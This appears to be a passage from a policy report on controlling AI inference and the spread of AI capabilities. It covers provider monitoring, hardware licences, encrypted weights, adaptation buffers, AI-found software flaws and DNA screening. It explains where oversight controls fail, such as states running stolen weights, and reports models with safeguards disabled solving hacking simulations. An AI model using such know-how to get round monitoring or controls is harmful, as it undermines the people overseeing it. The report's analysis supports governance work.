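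A provider's view of its customers' activity depends on the service it sells. A company that hosts a model for its customers knows which model is running and can usually read the prompts and answers. A company that rents out hardware sees bills, power use and traffic, but not the customer's code or data. According to Heim and colleagues, such a provider can easily close an account, but can't currently block a particular model without looking inside the customer's work. If a criminal group put stolen weights on a rented server, the provider's best protection would be knowing who the customer was, although false documents and hacked accounts weaken that protection.

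Some cloud providers also develop AI or have close ties to a company that does. They would be reporting on their own business, so Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspections and whistleblower protections in these cases.

American law came close to a general system of customer checks. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 export rule has some of the same effect because it gives exporters a reason to ask who a data centre's customers will be. But a criminal who rents one server is far below the rule's limit of about 750 H100s. In the EU, operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more have to report their energy use, which doesn't show what models they run.

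Providers also impose conditions by contract. Ansari reports that Google's cloud service logs prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, regardless of Anthropic's data retention policy. A record-keeping system is already partly in place for people who use models through commercial platforms.

### Ansari's survey of twenty controls

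In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari rated twenty controls on inference by how ready they are for use. Six monitor what a system does, seven help outsiders verify it, and seven restrict it.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Customer accounts, token counts, output filters, rate limits, off-switches |
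| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Only the idea exists | 1 | Energy measurements for each request, as a tool of regulation |

Companies built most of these fifteen controls to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out capacity, and the top rating doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on them. Reports of capability tests count as deployable, for example, but no provider in the survey signs the results cryptographically, so a reader has to trust whoever ran the test. The four providers also each filter outputs differently, so a law that simply required filtering would give people different protection depending on which company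 they used.

Ansari then assessed how well each of the 20 controls would work against different adversaries. He judged 13 adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a moderately capable user and 3 against a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, 17 were inadequate and 3 gave partial protection: protected hardware, signed records of an agent's actions, and rate limits.

Nearly all the controls depend on a cooperative platform, which a state with its own data centres doesn't need. Even the partial rating for rate limits looks generous. Ansari assumes the state would still need a commercial platform to operate at large scale, but a government with stolen weights and enough chips could do without one.

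The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored 7 of the 20 controls for readiness, agreed on 5, and rated the other 2 one step less ready. Those two changes would reduce the number of deployable controls from 15 to 13. Agreement was 0.74 on the usual measure, where 1 is perfect, and 0.53 on a version that treats small and large disagreements alike. Nobody else checked the ratings against adversaries. The evidence on Amazon's service came from keyword searches of a manual of about 4,800 pages, and all the company documents date from May 2026. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the finding about states is more reliable because it follows from who controls the servers.

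### Location checks and licences that expire

Ansari relies on hardware controls for models on private machines. One such control is a location check. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key installed at the factory, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow network makes a chip seem further away than it is, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at proving that it has left.

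Location checks would be most useful against smuggling. They would also support cloud providers' claims about where they process data, because current records show where a provider sent a request but not which chip handled it. But they would not provide any information about the model a chip is running.

Expiring licences would let the authority stop a chip by withholding a renewal. In a design that Ansari describes in an earlier survey of hardware controls, small security circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance of computation, which falls as the chip works. The chip stops when the allowance runs out, unless a new licence with a valid digital signature tops it up. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

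Other designs put a separate guard processor inside a sealed casing or adapt the counters that H100s already contain. A guard processor is easier to protect, but the design depends entirely on that one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The existing counters would be the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because Nvidia built them to find faults. Ansari says on-chip metering needs research and development, and cites a review that found no working prototype.

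Even a perfect licence would limit how much a chip computes but wouldn't control what it computes. Processing 100 million tokens with GLM-5, the token budget for AISI's longest simulated attack, takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 at full speed could perform that many operations in a little over two hours. An allowance large enough for a normal day's work would also cover the attack, so the authority would still need to know which owners to refuse.

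### Weights that run only on approved chips

Encryption could tie a model to particular chips. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A typical system would work like this:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key that never leaves it, and certifies a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only that chip can decrypt.
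2. The developer encrypts the weights with a separate file key and distributes only the encrypted file.
3. When someone wants to run the model, the chip sends the developer's server a signed report of its identity and the software it is running.
4. The server compares the report with a list of approved chips and software. If everything matches, it encrypts the file key for that chip and sends it, perhaps with an expiry date.
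5. The chip decrypts the file key in its protected area, uses it to decrypt the weights, and runs the model. The user sees answers but never the weights.
6. When the permission expires, the chip deletes the file key and has to apply for it again.

A frontier-scale model needs several chips, so each must pass the check and the links between them need encryption too.

How much this would help depends on the form in which the weights got out.

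| Weights | Effect of the system |
|---|---|
| Stolen while encrypted | The thief can't run them without an approved chip and the file key |
| Stolen in ordinary form | None |
| Published in encrypted form | The developer can set conditions and stop renewing permission, but users can't inspect or freely modify the model |
| Published in ordinary form | None |
| Already downloaded, like those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | None |

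The system would be most valuable for closed models that run in many buildings or on contractors' machines, because a copied file would no longer be enough to run the model. Developers would still need their own security, since anyone who obtained an unencrypted copy from them could run it anywhere. The system also wouldn't prevent distillation, because users could still train another model on the answers they receive.

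Much of the hardware exists. Nvidia's H100 and B200 have a protected mode, and Google rents out protected servers. But as of May 2026, none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offered this protection to customers of their model services. He rates it as near-term and blames the delay on companies' product decisions. The main technical doubt is whether the protection would hold against a state with physical access to the chip.

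A government could go further and require chips to run only models on an approved list. New chips then wouldn't run the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. They also wouldn't run any small model that a student or company had trained or fine-tuned until somebody approved it.

### How long uncontrolled chips would remain

Licences and location checks affect only the chips that contain them. If shops also sell similar machines without these controls, anyone who wants to avoid the controls will buy one of those. A mandate would therefore have to cover every kind of hardware that can run a dangerous model, including desktop computers with a lot of memory. That would end the free spread of inference hardware that defines a training-only regime. Encrypted weights are a partial exception, because they won't run on uncontrolled machines. But if one unencrypted copy leaks, those machines can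 run it.

A mandate would also leave existing chips as they are. If a fraction r of them goes out of use each year, the share remaining after t years is

(1 − r)^t

No reliable figure for r is available, so the rates in the table are hypothetical.

| Chips going out of use each year | Still in use after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
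| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |

If 20% of the remaining chips went out of use each year, nearly 2.2 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would still be in use after ten years. If each had as much memory as an H100, together they would have enough for about 68,000 copies of the original Kimi K3. Owners might also keep unlocked chips longer once new ones came with restrictions. Old chips use more electricity per answer, but this matters little to someone who needs only a few answers.

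The stock of uncontrolled chips would keep growing while engineers developed the controls. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Suppose 100 million uncontrolled chips are in use when a government decides to act, manufacturers sell 40 million a year, 20% of chips in use are retired each year, and development takes four years. By the time the first controlled chip goes on sale, there are 159 million uncontrolled ones. Four years later, about two-thirds of all chips in use have controls, but 65 million don't. Ten years after the decision, 42 million uncontrolled chips remain, compared with 11 million if the controls had been ready at the start.

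A training-only regime would make this worse by encouraging sales of inference hardware. If yearly sales were 80 million, the stock would be 277 million when the mandate began. A government that might want built-in controls later therefore has a reason to develop them early, even if it never switches them on.

### Surveillance, power and trade

The privacy objection is much stronger for inference than for training. Heim and colleagues answer it by limiting checks to a few large companies, relying mostly on billing and technical data, and reporting only suspected violations. That is reasonable for training, but someone using a finished model to cause harm may be an individual with a small account, and a provider might have to read prompts to find that person. Users' prompts include questions about their health, work and politics. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance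 of communications, and considers it unsettled whether privacy law would allow enough monitoring to enforce rules effectively.

Protected hardware might let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which model it used, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues think this is promising but note that nobody has fully tested it in commercial use. They also point out that governments would be tempted to misuse any access they gained. China's intelligence law requires companies to help the state, and in 2022 the American government used a surveillance law to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

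Licences also give whoever signs them the power to turn off other people's computers. A government could use that power against a newspaper or a foreign rival, and a fault in the licensing system could shut down computers at hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Duties on cloud providers could also strengthen the largest ones, which can most easily afford the compliance work. An independent appeals process and a regulator separate from the chipmakers would reduce these dangers but would not remove the power to turn computers off.

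Controls can also drive away trade, because foreign buyers have good reason to avoid chips that the US government could disable, and cloud customers can move to countries with fewer checks. Heim and colleagues therefore want international rules, perhaps with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. They admit that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners lead in making the chips. Inference also crosses borders easily, since a user in one country may send a request to a company in another, which processes it in a third.

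Some of these controls are much more burdensome than others. Identity checks on customers who rent large clusters affect few people and use data that providers already have. Encrypting the weights of the most dangerous closed models is also a fairly small burden, since it restricts only the people who run those models. Monitoring everyone's prompts is much harder to justify when a serious criminal can run an open-weight model on a desktop instead. Compulsory licences for all inference chips would restrict freedom and trade the most, and they would take a decade or more to have their full effect because of the existing stock of chips.

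## Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Controls on training and publication can keep a dangerous capability away from most people for a while. Cheaper training, published weights and better small models all shorten that time. On this view, controlling training mainly delays the capability's spread, and the value of doing so depends on what people do in the meantime.

### The access effect and the performance effect

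Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how capabilities spread with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so both functions rise over time.

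The first result is an access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is a performance effect: the same budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described both effects for training data.

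Suppose a model with a new capability costs $100 million to train at first. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and the price of compute halves every 2.1 years, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. A developer with $1 million could train a model with that capability after 3.2 years, and one with $10,000 could do so after 6.4 years. But after 3.2 years, a developer with $100 million could train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a similar estimate, a thousandfold fall in cost over five years.

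When a model's weights are published, its capabilities spread within months instead of years, because people no longer have to train the model themselves. A regulator that wants more time to prepare therefore has more to gain from delaying publication than from keeping training expensive.

Recent hacking tests are consistent with the performance effect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, two OpenAI models had solved a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the models succeeded in every completed run.

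The leading developers don't always stay ahead. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further spending gains little and followers catch up. If performance on a dangerous capability levelled off in the same way, defenders could no longer count on having a better model, though they could still run more copies. Some specialised models also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that an early AlphaFold used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so a dangerous biological tool might first appear outside the largest companies.

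### The adaptation buffer

The table applies the average lags given earlier to Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

| Stage | Time after the first frontier model | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| A closed frontier model has the capability | – | April 2026 |
| An open-weight model matches it | 4–6 months | August–October 2026 |
| A model on one gaming GPU matches it | 6–12 months | October 2026–April 2027 |

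These lags are based on general tests, and hacking skills may spread faster or slower. Someone with several expensive desktops can skip the last stage by running a large open model as soon as its weights are released.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes an adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the release of open equivalents and that researchers forecast capabilities before any model has them. Testing before release also matters, because a developer that discovers a capability only afterwards has already used up some of the buffer.

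Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. She compares keeping one capability scarce to running nuclear controls if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Export controls might therefore limit who can build a frontier model, but they can't stop someone from connecting eight GPUs in a basement.

She doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough, particularly if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly improves existing models. She also excludes AI systems that escape human control from her argument, because society has little experience of adapting to that.

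### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on training and release act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Adaptation can make the dangerous use harder (avoid), make it less likely to succeed (defend) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

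The table sorts examples from Bernardi, Toner and Pilz and their colleagues into these three groups.

| | Cyberattack on a power grid or hospital | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prosecute attackers across borders, detect intruders early | Screen DNA orders, control laboratory equipment |
| Defend | Fix software flaws, share information about attacks | Watch for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment |
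| Remedy | Backup power, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, compensation | Produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring the results. Carrying out responses can be very slow. For example, society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

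### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) names Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft among them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

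Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which many companies depend on but volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
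| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched. Anthropic could fairly answer then that the usual 90 days before publishing details of a flaw had barely begun. By November, that period had ended for the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group still had no known patch.

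Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but someone must first check that it is real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. It also quotes Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them added since September. Anthropic's higher figure may still be too low, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

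Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and credited AI for the volume. It also reports that Microsoft had issued over 5,100 fixes for the year by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Early access therefore seems to help most where the organisation that finds a flaw also has the staff to repair it.

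Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust results it won't publish in detail. Publishing the details before users have updated their software would help attackers, but outsiders can't fully check the results without them. If other models are nearly as good, the partners' head start was shorter than the release dates suggest.

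### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. A company can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and by checking who the customer is before shipping. Someone who has an AI model's instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain the DNA. Pilz and colleagues point out that screening could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the necessary knowledge were widely available.

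In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for rules on screening DNA orders, tied to federal research money. The White House published a framework in April 2024 under which federally funded buyers were to use only companies that screened, starting in April 2025. President Trump revoked the order and, in May 2025, told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. As of mid-2025, no federal law required every American DNA seller to screen its orders.

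Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had described its Deep Research system as close to being able to do this. Open-weight models have since overtaken later OpenAI models, so if she was right, that buffer has probably ended. But the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear sign that models helped novices finish the work, so she may have dated the buffer's start too early.

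### Months needed and months available

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Patch one serious open-source flaw | About 2 weeks on average, once reported |
| Give users time to install the patch before publishing details | About 45 days by convention |
| Clear the open-source backlog of November 2026 | Nearly 4 years at the recent rate |
| Bring in the planned American DNA screening rule | 18 months from the order to the start date |

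A buffer of four to six months is plenty of time to patch one flaw but not thousands. The backlog estimate assumes that maintainers keep patching about 100 flaws a month, as they did between May and November, and that nobody reports new ones. It is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic doesn't know of every patch and many of the flaws are minor. The screening rule would not have been ready within even the longer lag for gaming GPUs unless officials had started work on it well before the capability appeared.

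### Harms that favour the attacker

More warning doesn't help much if there is no good defence to build. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Toner replies that defences need not use AI. Screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment can reduce the danger without a cure for each new pathogen. But a buyer refused by one DNA company can try another, and stockpiled equipment protects people only once somebody has noticed the outbreak.

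If no adequate defence exists, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the capability, and should prepare to do so before it appears. A training cap or a ban on publication would then have to do more than delay the capability's spread, but the access effect would weaken either measure every year.

### Old systems and slow institutions

A patch protects only the machines that install it. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes attackers still using the previous year's flaws because fixes had been delayed too long. It also describes an operation that targeted more than 1.4 million web domains through flaws in WordPress add-ons. Finding and fixing more flaws can increase the risk for owners who don't update, since a patch can help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

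Keeping flaws secret isn't a lasting alternative. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often. Oracle has also moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and Microsoft has extended free updates for the older Windows 10 until October 2027.

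Owners can also protect themselves before a patch arrives, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good activity logs. When they patch, they can start with the flaws that attackers already use. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 had reached the American government's list of known exploited flaws. The list omits attacks that nobody has noticed, so it is a sensible guide to what to fix first but doesn't show the whole danger.

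Public bodies may adapt more slowly than companies. The American standards agency NIST added detailed analysis to over 42,000 catalogued security flaws in 2025. It could not keep up with the growing number, so it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are using or that affect government and critical software. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but many flaws get less analysis. A shorter lag before capabilities spread would leave even less time for such changes, and much less for a new law.

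Restrictions that delay the spread of AI capabilities may also lead some users to hide their use, as opponents of restrictions argue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) supports this argument by citing a survey in which 69% of 302 organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey provides little evidence about criminals who run downloaded models, because they are very different from employees who use a public chatbot against company rules.

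### How to tell whether defence keeps pace

The number of serious flaws without a patch would be a better measure of whether defence is keeping pace than the number of flaws found, which rises when models improve even if nobody repairs anything. It would also help to track how long owners take to install a patch and how soon attackers exploit the flaw. If defence is keeping pace, most important systems should be up to date before attacks begin.

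A direct test would use copies of typical company networks. When a capability appeared, testers would measure how often a closed frontier model could break in. Months later, they would update the copies only as much as real companies had updated theirs, then repeat the test with the first open-weight model of similar ability. A much lower success rate would suggest that defenders had used the time between tests well. A fixed simulation can't show this because it measures only the attacker's progress.

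Governments can do some of this testing quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Kimi K3's release and included a test of whether models could turn known flaws into working attacks. For DNA screening, inspectors could place disguised but harmless test orders with many sellers and count how many orders the sellers fill. An attacker needs only one seller to ship the order, so a high average detection rate would not be enough.
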